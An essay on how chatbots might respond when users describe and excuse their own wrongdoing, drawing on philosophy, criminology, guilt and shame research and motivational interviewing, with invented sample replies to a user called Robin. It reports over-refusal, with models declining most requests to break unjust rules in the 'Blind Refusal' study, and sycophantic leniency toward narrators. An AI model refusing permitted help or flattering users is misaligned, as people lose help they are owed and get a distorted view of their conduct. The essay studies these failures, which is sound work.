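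*The Power of Excuses*, a philosophy paper, gives one example of a justified act and one of a wrong act that may be partly excused. In the first, a villain threatens to kill a parent's child unless the parent compliments his hideous sweater. The parent does, and the lie needs no excuse because it is justified. In the second, police intimidate a witness into giving false testimony, and a court convicts an innocent person. The witness acts wrongly because the threats, though serious, are not as serious as the innocent person's years in prison. The pressure may still make the witness less to blame.

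The paper also proposes that an excuse works by showing that someone who did wrong had a decent intention at the time, contrary to what we would usually infer. They may not have realized what they were doing, or they may have meant to act well but lost control through fear or exhaustion. Giving in to temptation is not an excuse, because the person has then abandoned the good intention. Losing control through carelessness is not an excuse either. For example, someone who knows that they snap at colleagues without their morning coffee should have drunk some or put off the conversation.

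Someone with a good excuse may still have something to put right. If you drop a housemate's favorite mug while carefully washing up, you are hardly to blame, but you still owe an apology and perhaps a new mug. If somebody else broke it, you owe neither. A chatbot can therefore accept Robin's excuse completely and still say that Robin owes Sam an apology.

Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between justification and excuse. Baron, in *Justifications and excuses*, asks whether someone who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief is justified or excused. *Being Fully Excused* argues that ignorance, duress and compulsion, which philosophers usually class as excuses, can affect whether an act was permissible. The distinction matters because Robin could rightly repeat a justified act in the same circumstances, but should try not to repeat one that was only excusable.

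### Three other versions of Robin's day

In one version, the manager insists on having the report by noon, Sam sends the figures at 11:50, and checking them takes an hour. When the manager asks what went wrong, Robin says the figures came late. This is true and explains the missed check. Robin was probably also justified in sending the report, but could have warned people that nobody had checked it.

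In another version, Sam sends the figures on time, but the manager threatens to fire whoever caused the mistake. Robin panics and blames Sam, which is still wrong, though fear makes Robin less to blame. According to *The Power of Excuses*, a threat excuses someone only if it disrupts their reasoning or self-control. If Robin had calmly weighed the options and chosen to blame Sam, the threat would be a defense only if it justified the lie, and saving one's own job seems a poor reason to endanger a colleague's. Robin's panic may explain the lie, but not the failure to correct it after calming down.

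In the last version, Robin checks the figures properly, and a software fault changes the total afterwards. The manager asks when the figures arrived, and Robin says "about ten", although Sam had sent them at 9:45. Nobody gets into trouble. Three evenings later, Robin is still asking the chatbot whether this was a betrayal of Sam. An accurate view would now reduce Robin's self-blame.

### The same words with different facts

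Robin could send the same message in several of these situations. The table lists four sentences from the message, with facts that would make each one a warranted excuse or a poor one.

| What Robin types | Facts that make it a warranted excuse | Facts that make it a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| "Our manager had told me to get the report out by noon whatever happened." | The figures arrived at 11:50, and the check takes an hour. | The figures arrived at nine, and Robin put off the check. |
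| "Four of us had our names on it, and none of the others checked it either." | The team had never agreed who would do the check. | The check was Robin's job. |
| "We sent round a corrected version the next morning, so it did no damage." | Nobody had used the wrong total, and nobody got the blame. | The manager told Sam off. |
| "And if Sam didn't leave everything to the last minute, none of this would have happened." | Sam sent the figures too late to check. | Sam sent the figures on time. |

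The wording is the same in both cases, so a model can't use it to tell them apart. If 100 people send a chatbot the sentence about Sam, and it is a fair complaint from 60 of them, a chatbot that agrees with everyone misleads 40 people, while one that doubts everyone is unfair to 60. Making the chatbot stricter or more lenient changes which people it misjudges, but it can't judge everyone correctly without more information.

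The chatbot can get some of that information by asking questions. If it asks when the figures arrived and how long the check takes, an honest user may notice that the deadline doesn't explain much. But the answers still come from Robin, who may misremember or leave things out.

People who know the wrongdoer are better placed to judge an excuse. *The Power of Excuses* gives the example of a partner who makes a snide remark while driving. Someone who knows that heavy traffic makes this partner unusually stressed may accept that as an excuse, though they wouldn't accept it from most people. Someone who knows that a colleague thrives on deadlines might reject overwork as that colleague's excuse. A friend of Robin's might know that Robin panics whenever this manager is angry, or that Robin blames somebody every quarter, but a chatbot is less likely to know either.

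Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models go easier on narrators who add that the other person has done the same thing before. Training a model to ignore such claims could make it miss the most important fact in the story, because the claims are sometimes true.

### People whom a suspicious AI could harm

Some tests of sycophancy can't detect when a model wrongly blames people. In Cheng and colleagues' set of 2,000 Reddit posts, every post's top comment blamed the poster, so a model that blamed everybody would have got a perfect score. A developer who relied on that test alone could end up with a chatbot that wrongly blames a lot of people.

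A chatbot that treats every excuse as suspect may be especially risky for people describing someone who has abused them. Someone might write, "I lied to my husband about where I was because he'd have made my life hell." They could have been having an affair or seeing a domestic violence adviser. The chatbot might classify "he'd have made my life hell" as blaming the victim and ask how the husband felt about the lie.

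Abused people may also confess to things that sound bad out of context, such as reading a partner's messages or hitting back. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some people hold back through a series of provocations and then respond to them all at once. An abused person who does this can look like the aggressor to anyone who hears only about the last incident. Abusers often tell their victims that they brought the abuse on themselves, and a chatbot that keeps looking for the user's share of the fault could reinforce this.

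The chatbot can't believe every such account, because abusers may describe themselves as the ones being abused. But doubting someone who is in danger could discourage them from getting help. The chatbot can take the danger seriously and talk about safety without first deciding who is to blame for what.

Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep fearing that they have done something wrong, and try to settle the fear by confessing or asking for reassurance. The Robin who got a time wrong by fifteen minutes might be one of them. A chatbot that searches for hidden fault will find one, because the time was wrong, and will give Robin something new to worry about. Constant reassurance may not help either, since clinicians often think it helps keep the fear going. The accurate answer is that the slip was trivial and Robin owes nobody anything. If Robin asks the same question every evening,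 the repetition is probably a better clue to what is wrong than any detail of the story.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) offers more direct evidence about people who break unjust rules. It used a model to write 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. The rule was fair in a control group of requests, and in the rest there was a good reason to break it, such as an illegitimate authority behind the rule or an emergency it hadn't allowed for. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers and landlords. Automated checks were meant to remove any case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule.

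The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. GPT-5.4 then classified the replies without being told which model had written them. Two human reviewers also classified 200 replies, and they agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on whether each reply helped, deflected or flatly refused.

The models gave usable help in 24.6 percent of replies about rules people had good reason to break, and in 4.2 percent of replies about fair rules. So they distinguished somewhat between the two, but still declined about three-quarters of the requests that deserved help. Some of these requests called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to get past a security system. Even when the researchers left those out, the models declined 59.6 percent of the rest.

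In 57.5 percent of replies about bad rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. More than half of the replies that declined to help included such a discussion. The true figures may be lower, because GPT-5.4 tended to find such discussion more often than the human reviewers did.

The most permissive model, Grok-4, helped with 58.0 percent of requests to break bad rules and 33.5 percent of requests to break fair ones. It was less than twice as likely to help when the rule was bad than when it was fair, whereas the models as a group were almost six times as likely. The GPT-5.4 versions were the least permissive, helping with 7.7 to 10.8 percent of requests to break bad rules. Pattison and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude did best, but no model reliably helped people break bad rules while refusing to help them break fair ones.

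These requests were about breaking a rule in the future, whereas Robin is describing something that has already happened. A model might refuse to help someone dodge a parking rule but be kind to someone who had parked illegally while rushing a relative to hospital. The study also left out cases where people might reasonably disagree about the rule, and self-serving reasoning is probably hardest to spot in those cases. One of the researchers' examples of a justified exception is a driver who speeds through a school zone because they are late for work, which is an odd choice, although the automated checks should have removed requests like that.

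Even so, the results for Grok-4 show that a more permissive model isn't necessarily better at telling good reasons from bad ones. The same is probably true of a model that developers have made harsher about excuses.

### The challenge from criminology

Some excuses are true, and some criminologists question whether even false ones do much harm. In 2005, Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reviewed five decades of research on Sykes and Matza's techniques of neutralization. They argued that the theory had received mixed support partly because researchers had used it to explain why people start offending. They thought it made more sense to ask how excuses help people continue offending or stop. They also rejected the ideas that all excuses are bad and that people must accept complete responsibility to reform.

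In *A fundamental attribution error?*, Maruna and Mann (2006) apply this criticism to treatment programs for offenders, many of which try to eliminate what psychologists call "cognitive distortions". They object that the term covers very different things, including beliefs that support offending, what people think while they offend, and the excuses they make afterwards. Outside prisons, most people regard making excuses afterwards as normal and even healthy, and it isn't clear that these excuses lead to more crime.

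People commonly explain other people's behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances. Maruna and Mann suggest that experts may be making this mistake when they treat an offender's excuse as a sign of a criminal mind. They also suggest treating some excuses as clues to what puts a person at risk of offending again. If a man says that he was drunk, for example, discussing his drinking may be more useful than arguing about whether it excuses him. Maruna and Mann would rather help offenders take responsibility for the future than insist that they take responsibility for the past.

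Much of the evidence concerns men convicted of sexual offenses, because treatment programs have long expected them to admit what they did. These crimes are far more serious than anything Robin did, so the findings may not apply to cases like Robin's. According to Ware and Mann (2012), programs usually expect a detailed account that doesn't blame outside causes and that matches the victim's or the official version. They conclude that research has not established that failing to give such an account predicts reoffending.

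Public Safety Canada's *Is Denial Always A Problem For Sexual Offenders?* (2008) reports on a study that used official records to follow 1,052 men, in three groups, for an average of five to eight years. Overall, those who denied their offenses were no more likely to commit another sexual offense than those who admitted them. Among men who had abused only relatives, however, about 15 percent of those who denied it reoffended, compared with about 5 percent of those who admitted it. Denial is also different from making an excuse, since a man who says "I was drunk" may be admitting what he did.

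Excuses might even help some people stop offending. *While This Does Not in Any Way Excuse My Conduct* describes interviews with 15 men who had left prison after convictions for sexual offenses against children. Those who had been out for less than nine years tended to deny responsibility, while those who had been out longer did so less. The article argues that their excuses helped them reject the label "sex offender" and build a new identity. This is plausible, but the study was small and all the interviews took place after the men's release, so it can't show that the excuses helped. The men might have reformed for other reasons and then needed excuses less as the years passed.

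### Excuses that help wrongdoing continue

The best reply to the criminologists is that some ways of excusing wrongdoing do seem to sustain it. In *Moral Disengagement Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, Fagan, Shulman and colleagues (2011) interviewed 1,169 young men with felony convictions twice a year for three years. The men's offending declined faster when their moral disengagement fell. This held after the researchers accounted for callousness, which could have caused both. Official records showed a similar link, so the finding doesn't depend only on the men's own reports.

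The study can't prove that changing someone's excuses changes their behavior. Romera and colleagues found no such link when they compared each Spanish adolescent with his or her own usual levels, although they studied bullying in ordinary schools. Fagan and colleagues also measured general attitudes, such as agreement with the statement "Some people deserve to be treated like animals", rather than how participants explained a particular crime.

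A much larger body of research also found that general attitudes predicted reoffending. Public Safety Canada's *Attitudes supportive of sex offending predict recidivism* (2013) summarizes a meta-analysis of 45 studies with 13,782 offenders. Men who believed that sexual offending was acceptable or did no harm were more likely to reoffend. The researchers, who included Mann, deliberately left out excuses that offenders made afterwards, such as "I didn't mean to do it". Their results fit Maruna and Mann's view that treatment should focus on beliefs that support offending.

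Evidence about the excuses themselves is more limited. Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2008), in *Denial and Minimization Among Sexual Offenders*, found that a yes-or-no measure of denial and minimization didn't predict sexual reoffending. In a subgroup of 102 men who had no further treatment, how much they minimized their offenses did help predict it, but only in combination with their estimated risk. Mulder and van Dijk's experiments are closer to Robin's situation. In those experiments, writing excuses left some people more inclined to cheat again than writing objections did.

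The criminologists are probably right that an excuse made afterwards is weak evidence that someone will do the same thing again, and there is no good evidence that demanding a full confession prevents a repeat. But an excuse can turn into a belief that makes it easier to do wrong again. "I panicked when the manager shouted" explains one bad moment and helps Robin see what to prepare for. Robin could use "Sam had it coming" to justify blaming Sam again next quarter. A chatbot has more reason to question the second excuse, even if both contain some truth.

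Studies of reoffending also leave out whether the person repairs the harm already done. Even if Robin never blames a colleague again, Sam will still be in trouble until somebody corrects the story. An excuse that has no effect on Robin's future behavior can still hurt Sam if it stops Robin from telling the manager the truth. Taking responsibility for the future helps only if it includes putting the past right, as it would if Robin went to the manager the next morning.

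### Aiming for an accurate view

A model should therefore aim to give users an accurate view of their own responsibility. It should help Robin see that blaming Sam was wrong in the original story, and help Robin stop worrying in the version where Robin got a time slightly wrong.

A false excuse might sometimes be better for a person than the truth, for instance if it helps them leave their old life behind. That gives a chatbot some reason to let them keep the excuse when the wrong is long past and nothing is left to repair. But a chatbot can't easily tell when a false excuse will help, and an accurate account can often give the same relief. Robin can admit "I panicked and did something unfair" and still be a decent person, whereas saying "Sam had it coming" would add to the wrong done to Sam.

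Because the chatbot has only Robin's account, it will often be unsure what happened, but it can still draw some conclusions that don't depend on the missing facts. If Robin says that the check got missed and that the manager has heard only about Sam's timing, the chatbot can say plainly that the manager has an incomplete picture, whether or not the figures were late. If it avoided judgement altogether, Robin might take that as approval.

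Other conclusions depend on facts that Robin probably knows but hasn't given, and the chatbot can make its answer conditional on them. If the figures arrived at 11:50, Robin had no time to check them and isn't to blame for not checking them, but if they arrived at nine, the deadline explains very little.

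## Which ways of replying help people take responsibility

Suppose a chatbot helps Robin see the day accurately. Robin accepts that missing the check was a lapse and that blaming Sam was unfair, but then goes to bed and never mentions it again, which leaves Sam no better off. *Accountability* means acknowledging one's actual part in a wrong and being ready to answer for it and put it right. To be accountable, Robin would have to tell the manager about the missed check, put up with the manager's annoyance, and apologize to Sam.

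Psychologists and counsellors have studied for decades what helps people take responsibility for wrongdoing. The participants wrote alone, kept diaries or talked to a counsellor, but none talked to a chatbot. Any advice for an AI based on these studies is therefore an inference, and some of these inferences go further beyond the evidence than others.

### Feeling bad, saying sorry and being accountable

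Researchers usually define *guilt* as feeling bad about something one did and *shame* as feeling bad about the kind of person one is. *When style meets strategy*, a paper on how people manage these emotions, makes the same distinction but adds that the two overlap and that their effects depend on the situation. Either feeling might push Robin to act, but neither amounts to accountability, since Robin could feel terrible all week without telling the manager anything.

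People can use self-punishment to get rid of guilt without changing or repairing anything, according to *Working Through Psychological Needs Following Transgressions to Arrive at Self-Forgiveness*, a handbook chapter from the research program of the psychologists Lydia Woodyatt and Michael Wenzel. Many people who punish themselves this way also feel worse afterwards. Self-punishment can still look more like accountability because it involves doing something. Robin, for example, might work late every evening as penance.

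An apology can fall short too. The psychologist Karina Schumann lists eight things that a full apology may contain: remorse, acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, an explanation, a promise to behave better, acknowledgement of the harm, an admission of wrongdoing and a request for forgiveness. "Sorry you got caught up in that" contains at most one of these. *Why did I say sorry?*, a paper on workplace apologies, distinguishes apologies motivated by self-blame or by valuing the relationship from those motivated by convenience or fear of sanctions. If Robin apologized to Sam mainly so that Sam wouldn't complain to the manager, the apology would help to hide the wrong.

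### Guilt, shame and blaming others

The best-known evidence that guilt and shame lead to different behavior comes from *Two Faces of Shame* (Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez, 2014), a study of 476 jail inmates. Soon after the inmates arrived, researchers measured how prone they were to guilt, to shame, and to blaming other people or circumstances. They interviewed 332 of the inmates a year after release and obtained arrest records for 446.

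Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in their first year out. Proneness to shame didn't predict reoffending overall, apparently because it had two opposite effects. People prone to shame tended to blame others more, and so to reoffend more. Once the researchers accounted for blaming others, proneness to shame was associated with less reoffending.

Spice's thesis on 97 adolescent offenders also found less reoffending among those prone to guilt and more among those prone to shame. These studies measured people's general tendencies and didn't try to make anybody feel guilty or ashamed, so they can't show that a particular remark would have either effect. But they suggest that if a chatbot tells Robin "you're a dishonest colleague", Robin might deal with the shame by blaming Sam even more.

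Shame can also accompany constructive behavior, such as helping others and improving oneself. In *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation?* (2015), Leach and Cidam pooled 90 samples with 12,364 people and found that this depended largely on whether people could repair the failure. When the failure was more reparable, shame went with more constructive behavior, by about half a standard deviation (0.47). When it was less reparable, shame went with less, by about a third of a standard deviation (0.34). In a further analysis of 42 samples, shame and guilt had similar links to constructive behavior where repair was possible.

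This casts doubt on the simple advice to encourage guilt and avoid shame. Critics have also questioned the research behind that advice. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* points out that Tangney and Stuewig themselves concluded that some shame is better than none among serious offenders, and asks why that should be true only of this group.

Making people feel guilty makes them slightly more helpful, according to *The Relationship Between Guilt and Prosocial Behavior* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018), which combined 92 samples from 46 articles. Guilty people were more willing to help the person they had harmed than to help others. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 26 studies of messages that use guilt to persuade people, such as charity appeals. Neuroscience News reported that guilt seemed to work better when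 the message made clear that the problem could be changed and proposed something to do about it.

For now, Robin could undo most of the wrong in one conversation with the manager. A chatbot that points this out might do more good than one that tries to fine-tune how bad Robin feels.

### The rewards of refusing

Refusing to apologize can be rewarding, though apologizing may make people feel better in the long run. Okimoto, Wenzel and Hedrick, in *Refusing to apologize can have psychological benefits* (2013), report two studies in which people who refused to apologize had higher self-esteem than people who didn't refuse. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Who Never Apologize Are Probably Happier Than You*, participants recalled wrongs ranging from cutting someone off on the road to stealing, and some then wrote an email either apologizing or refusing to. An earlier version of the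 paper, *'I Make No Apology'* (Okimoto, Hedrick and Wenzel, 2011), attributed the benefit to a greater sense of power and of being true to one's own values.

The studies measured how people felt about themselves, not how refusing to apologize affected their friendships over the following months. The sample was also modest: Softpedia's *Researchers find that refusing to apologize sometimes makes people feel better* (2013) reports 228 Americans. Still, the result makes it risky for a chatbot to promise Robin that owning up will feel good. If Robin finds that refusing to apologize feels better tonight, Robin will have a reason to distrust everything else the chatbot said.

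### Which values to recall

People who refuse to apologize partly to protect their self-image might apologize more readily if something else protected it. Schumann (2014) tested this in *An affirmed self and a better apology* using *self-affirmation*, an exercise in which people reflect on values that matter to them. In two experiments, participants did either this exercise or a control task, then recalled an unresolved conflict in which they had harmed someone and wrote what they would say to that person. Independent readers checked each response for the eight elements of an apology and for four defenses: justifying the act, blaming the victim, making excuses and playing down the harm.

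People who had affirmed their values wrote fuller apologies and used fewer defenses. By Schumann's own account, the effect was the same in the second study whether people affirmed their values before or after recalling what they had done, and changes in mood didn't explain it.

But Woodyatt and Wenzel got a different result when they looked at how wrongdoers come to terms with what they did. In *genuine self-forgiveness*, people accept that they did wrong, work through it, and come to think well of themselves again. In *pseudo self-forgiveness*, they get the same relief by deciding that they weren't really responsible. Wenzel, Woodyatt and Hedrick warn in *No genuine self-forgiveness without accepting responsibility* that a questionnaire which asks only whether people feel good about themselves again may pick up pseudo self-forgiveness. A chatbot reply that clears Robin of responsibility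 offers this pseudo kind, and Robin's relief would look much the same as the genuine kind.

For *A needs-based perspective on self-forgiveness* (2014), Woodyatt and Wenzel asked people who had recently wronged someone to reflect on the value they had violated. This increased genuine self-forgiveness because people acknowledged their shame more, and it helped reconciliation and self-trust a week later. Reflecting on an unrelated value or recalling times when they had felt loved and accepted didn't increase genuine self-forgiveness. According to the handbook chapter, such exercises made people feel better without leading them to take more responsibility or make amends, and these people trusted themselves less over time.

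Two later studies of ordinary self-affirmation are also discouraging. In *A Self-Affirmation Intervention For Responsible Parties in Restorative Justice*, Gehman (2025) recruited 116 offenders in programs where they learn about the harm they caused and agree on a contract to make amends. Those who spent ten minutes writing about their values felt readier to carry out the contract and scored higher on understanding other people's feelings than those who wrote about something neutral. But they didn't take more responsibility, and they were no more likely to have completed the contract four months later. In a master's thesis, *Affirming Yourself as Imagined Offender*, Smeenk (2022) had 105 people imagine being an offender and found that self-affirmation had no effect on empathy, responsibility or willingness to apologize.

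*The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being*, a meta-analysis of 129 tests, found that self-affirmation slightly improves how people see themselves and how well they feel. This doesn't show whether it helps them take responsibility, since people can feel better about themselves without repairing the harm they did.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Schumann measured what people said they would say, while Woodyatt and Wenzel measured whether they accepted responsibility and wanted to make up. The choice of value may also matter. The handbook chapter reports that people who can choose a value to write about often pick one connected to what they did, and that those who do so take more responsibility. Smeenk's exploratory analysis also favored moral values such as respect or trust. If so, self-affirmation might have worked for Schumann's participants partly because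 some of them were already thinking about a value connected to what they did. Robin would then need to reflect on honesty or fairness, and being reminded of a talent for cooking would do little.

### Believing that people can change

Owning up may also be easier for people who think that character can change, since they can admit a fault without implying that they will always have it. Psychologists tested this with 60 couples in Canada, who kept diaries for a week and reported 295 offenses against their partners. They apologized for about 45 percent of the offenses, and accepted any responsibility in only half of those apologies. People who saw personality as changeable were no more likely to apologize than people who saw it as fixed, but when they did apologize, they were nearly twice as likely to accept responsibility.

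In a follow-up experiment, 45 Americans read an article saying either that personality can change or that it can't, then imagined committing three offenses, such as letting a neighbor's plants wilt. Those who read that personality can change admitted responsibility in 64 percent of their responses, compared with 46 percent in the other group. The researchers acknowledged that the experiment was underpowered.

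In a newer trial, *Changing Mindsets in Prison*, Peleg Koriat, Weimann Saks and Asraf (2026) tested the idea with 153 men in four Israeli prisons. Some of the men watched a video about people's ability to change before a program on victims' experiences. The video increased guilt, shame, remorse and support for restorative justice. It's encouraging that it had these effects on people who had done serious harm, although supporting restorative justice in principle is easier than facing one's own victim.

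The Canadian and American studies covered only cases where people were at least partly responsible. The researchers noted that somebody who believes in change might also accept blame they don't deserve, which could be dangerous in an abusive relationship.

### When calming down gets in the way

People who write to a chatbot about something they did wrong are often upset, but soothing them may make them less willing to put things right. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, 2022) reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 people. In several of them, participants listened to a recording that told them to focus on their breathing, which made them feel less guilty and less willing to make amends.

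In one of the experiments, described in the Foster School of Business' *Got Guilt?*, people wrote about a time they had wronged someone, and some then meditated. All of them divided an imaginary $100 among a birthday present for the person they had wronged, a charity for flood victims, and themselves. Those who had meditated gave 17 percent less to the present. In the last experiment, people who practiced *loving-kindness meditation*, which involves picturing others and wishing them well, were more inclined to contact and apologize to the person they had harmed than people who focused on their breathing.

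*Take a moment to apologize* found the opposite, that mindfulness exercises made people more likely to apologize, including for something they had done wrong in the laboratory. The study found some support for the explanation that the exercises reduced people's negative thoughts and feelings about themselves. Perhaps calming down removes both the guilt that pushes people to make amends and the defensiveness that stops them, and the result depends on which was stronger. A breathing exercise could then do harm if Robin is already close to telling the manager, but it might help if Robin is too agitated to think about anything except losing the job.

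Research on self-compassion, or treating one's own failings with kindness, is similarly divided. Vazeou-Nieuwenhuis (2018) concluded that being understanding towards one's failures promotes constructive responses to them. Woodyatt, Wenzel and a colleague found in *Two pathways to self-forgiveness* (2017) that self-compassion made people less self-punishing, but that reflecting on the violated value worked better for making amends a week later. Self-compassion may therefore suit the Robin who got a time wrong by fifteen minutes and can't stop worrying about it, because there is nothing to repair that Robin might neglect after feeling better.

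Relief can also come after repair. Carpenter, Carlisle and Tsang (2014) found in two studies, with 269 and 208 people, that making amends helps people forgive themselves, and they propose that this is partly because it makes self-forgiveness feel morally appropriate. Robin could still feel relief after giving Sam the correction.

### Motivational interviewing

Addiction counsellors have long experience with people who explain away what they do. In the 1960s and 1970s, many American counsellors thought they should break the person's denial by force. *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (2007) quotes a newspaper's account of a company doctor who surrounded an executive with critical colleagues, told him to "shut up and listen", and said alcoholics are liars.

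The psychologist William Miller developed a different method, *motivational interviewing*, in the early 1980s. The counsellor tries to draw out the person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing*, a summary of the method, lists techniques such as asking open questions, asking permission before giving advice, helping people see the gap between what they do and what they want from life, and agreeing on a plan. When someone resists, the counsellor takes it as a sign to try another approach.

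*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) explains why it is better for the client, rather than the counsellor, to voice the arguments for change. Most people with a drinking problem have mixed feelings about it. If a counsellor argues for one side, the client tends to defend the other, and may become more convinced of it by doing so. Mulder and van Dijk's experiments on writing excuses and objections are consistent with this reasoning.

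Miller, Benefield and Tonigan compared confrontation with listening in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993). They offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up with feedback about their drinking. The same counsellors confronted some clients and, with others, listened and drew out the clients' own concerns. A third group had to wait for the check-up. Clients in the listening group voiced about twice as many reasons for change, and about half as much resistance, as those who were confronted.

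The study's results were mixed, although it is sometimes remembered as proof that confrontation makes people drink more. Drinking fell by 57 percent within six weeks, and the two counselling styles did not differ in their overall effect on it. But clients whose counsellors confronted them more, whichever style the counsellors were supposed to use, tended to drink more a year later. The correlation was .65, which is very high for research of this kind.

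That correlation doesn't show which came first. Counsellors may have confronted clients because they were resisting, and those clients may have been going to keep drinking anyway. The size of the correlation is also uncertain with so few people. A cautious reading is that confrontation increased resistance, which the random assignment supports, and didn't help.

Later research on motivational interviewing is mostly favorable but uneven. By 2009 there had been more than 200 trials, and reviews of them reported benefits for problems including drinking, gambling and diet. There had also been trials for eating disorders, smoking and drug dependence that found no effect, and in some large trials the method worked at certain clinics and failed at others. In one trial with 1,726 clients, four sessions based on the method did about as well over three years as twelve sessions of either of two other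 treatments.

Researchers have also tried to find out why motivational interviewing works when it does. How often clients gave reasons for change didn't predict what they did later. The linguist Paul Amrhein then separated clients' commitments from the reasons, desires and needs they expressed, and found that only the strength of the commitments directly predicted whether they stayed off drugs. So saying "I know I should tell my manager" might matter less than saying "I'll tell my manager at nine".

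Applying this to Robin is a large extrapolation, even if the listener is a person rather than a chatbot. The drinkers in these trials had a habit that harmed themselves, and the method leaves the decision to them, whereas Robin harmed someone else. Sam deserves to be cleared whether or not Robin finds a personal reason to do it, so the listener has more reason to mention Sam if Robin doesn't. The drinkers had also come to a clinic for a check-up, while Robin may only want reassurance.

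### Six ways to reply to Robin

A *reply style* is a way of replying to someone who describes their own wrongdoing, such as agreeing, giving a verdict or asking about the other person. The research suggests six styles that might help people take responsibility. The sample replies are invented, and so is the pairing of each style with one or two of Bandura's mechanisms.

| Reply style | A short reply to Robin | Mechanism it addresses |
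|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the act | "Having to explain a mistake to your manager sounds stressful, especially after a deadline like that. Whether what you said about Sam was fair is a separate question." | Displacement of responsibility |
| Ask what the other person would say | "If Sam told a friend about today, how do you think the story would go?" | Dehumanization and attribution of blame |
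| Name the harm plainly | "It sounds as if your manager has heard about Sam's timing but not about the missed check, and Sam got told off." | Euphemistic labelling and distortion of consequences |
| Recall the user's own values | "You said the team deserves to know where things break down. Why does that matter to you, and how well did today fit with it?" | Moral justification |
| Separate the act from the person | "Today doesn't decide what sort of person you are, and neither does comparing it with last year. You gave your manager one explanation, and you can still correct it." | Advantageous comparison |
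| Turn to repair | "Whatever the other three should have caught, is there something that only you can put right with your manager?" | Diffusion of responsibility |

Acknowledging the feeling has the most support from counselling research. Before motivational interviewing existed, Miller trained nine counsellors to treat problem drinkers, and supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The ranking accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later, which is surprisingly high but based on only those nine counsellors. Extending this result to sympathy from a machine is an inference, and people may discount sympathy that takes no effort to give. If the chatbot keeps soothing Robin, it may also remove the guilt that would have sent Robin to the manager. A model's warmth can also turn into leniency, as Isley and colleagues found when they told models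 to be more receptive.

When Robin describes Sam as "a spreadsheet with legs", asking for Sam's version of events invites Robin to imagine what Sam's day was like. It might also bring out history that the first message omitted, such as other checks that Sam had quietly done. The loving-kindness experiment offers some indirect support, since thinking warmly about others was associated with a greater wish to apologize. But that experiment used a recorded meditation, and a chatbot's question may not have the same effect. Gehman's offenders also understood other people better without taking more responsibility, so Robin could picture Sam's misery accurately and still do nothing. Robin might also reply, "Sam would say it was fair enough." A chatbot should not ask this question of someone describing an abusive partner, because they have probably spent years considering what the partner would say.

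A counsellor can state an unwelcome fact without arguing over it. The drinkers in the 1993 trial got plain information about their drinking as part of the check-up, so naming the harm may not conflict with the warning about confrontation. It may also help to be specific. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* describes research by Conway and Peetz in which people who recalled a past wrong in specific terms went on to do more good, while people who recalled one in abstract terms tended to act consistently with it. By analogy, Robin might be more likely to do something about the harm in response to "Sam got told off" than to "you were unfair today".

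That analogy is limited because a chatbot knows less than the counsellors did. They based their feedback on an assessment of the client, but the chatbot has only Robin's message and could easily be wrong about who told whom what. Saying "It sounds as if" leaves Robin room to correct it. If Robin objects and the chatbot repeats the point more firmly, it would be using the kind of confrontation that produced resistance in the trial.

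The reply about values draws on an exercise in which Woodyatt and Wenzel ask people which value they violated, why it matters to them, and when they have acted in line with it. The handbook chapter advises letting people name the value themselves, because being told which value they violated could make them defensive. The sample reply avoids this by using a principle that Robin has already stated. But the participants in those studies were university students who had described something they regretted, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know how to help people who won't admit to any wrong. Robin might answer that the manager needed to hear about Sam precisely because openness matters so much. The chatbot would then have strengthened the moral justification it was meant to test.

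Robin's comparison with the colleague who hid a lost contract may mean "I'm not a liar like that". If one wrong answer doesn't make Robin a liar, Robin has less need to point to somebody worse. The studies of people who believe in change lend some support to this idea, and so does one of Woodyatt and Wenzel's studies. When wrongdoers in that study judged whether they could repair things, outsiders' respect or rejection seemed to matter to them as much as the victim's response. A chatbot is a sort of outsider, but whether its respect matters to users is a guess.

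This style can go wrong by separating the act from the person so thoroughly that nobody seems to have done it, as the comforting reply "That wasn't the real you" does. The handbook chapter gives the example of someone who has betrayed a friend's secret. If the betrayal doesn't reflect who they truly are, it becomes unclear who or what made them do it, and how they could stop it from happening again. The chatbot also has no way of knowing whether "You're a good person" is true. And if Robin blames a colleague every quarter, that pattern is evidence of what Robin is like, though Robin can still change it.

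The widest range of evidence supports turning the conversation to repair. Shame is associated with constructive behavior when people can fix the failure, guilt appeals work better when they propose an action, and commitments predicted behavior better than reasons did. Robin's point about the four names on the report is also less relevant to repair, because even if the others share responsibility for the missed check, only Robin can correct what Robin told the manager. However, none of this evidence comes from people who asked software for advice, and a user can ignore a chatbot more easily than a counsellor they will see again next week.

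A chatbot can also ask about repair too early, and if Robin doesn't yet accept that there is anything to repair, the question sounds like an accusation. It can also push people to apologize when they owe nothing. *Shame and Guilt-Proneness in Adolescents* notes that guilt becomes harmful when people have a distorted sense of responsibility for things beyond their control or have no opportunity to make amends. If the person harmed has died or has asked for no contact, "what could you say to them?" may only make things worse. The chatbot can also fail by writing the apology itself, since Robin could then send one with all eight elements, perfectly written, without having thought about any of them.

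Robin may also try to make amends in a way that avoids the difficult part. If Robin says, "I'll buy Sam a coffee tomorrow", the chatbot can welcome the idea and ask what the manager will still believe afterwards.

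## What happened when chatbots challenged users or urged reflection

A few researchers have had people discuss their own conduct with chatbots, which were not used in the research behind those six replies to Robin. One large trial also tracked how participants behaved over the following month.

### Inviting people to discuss a removed comment

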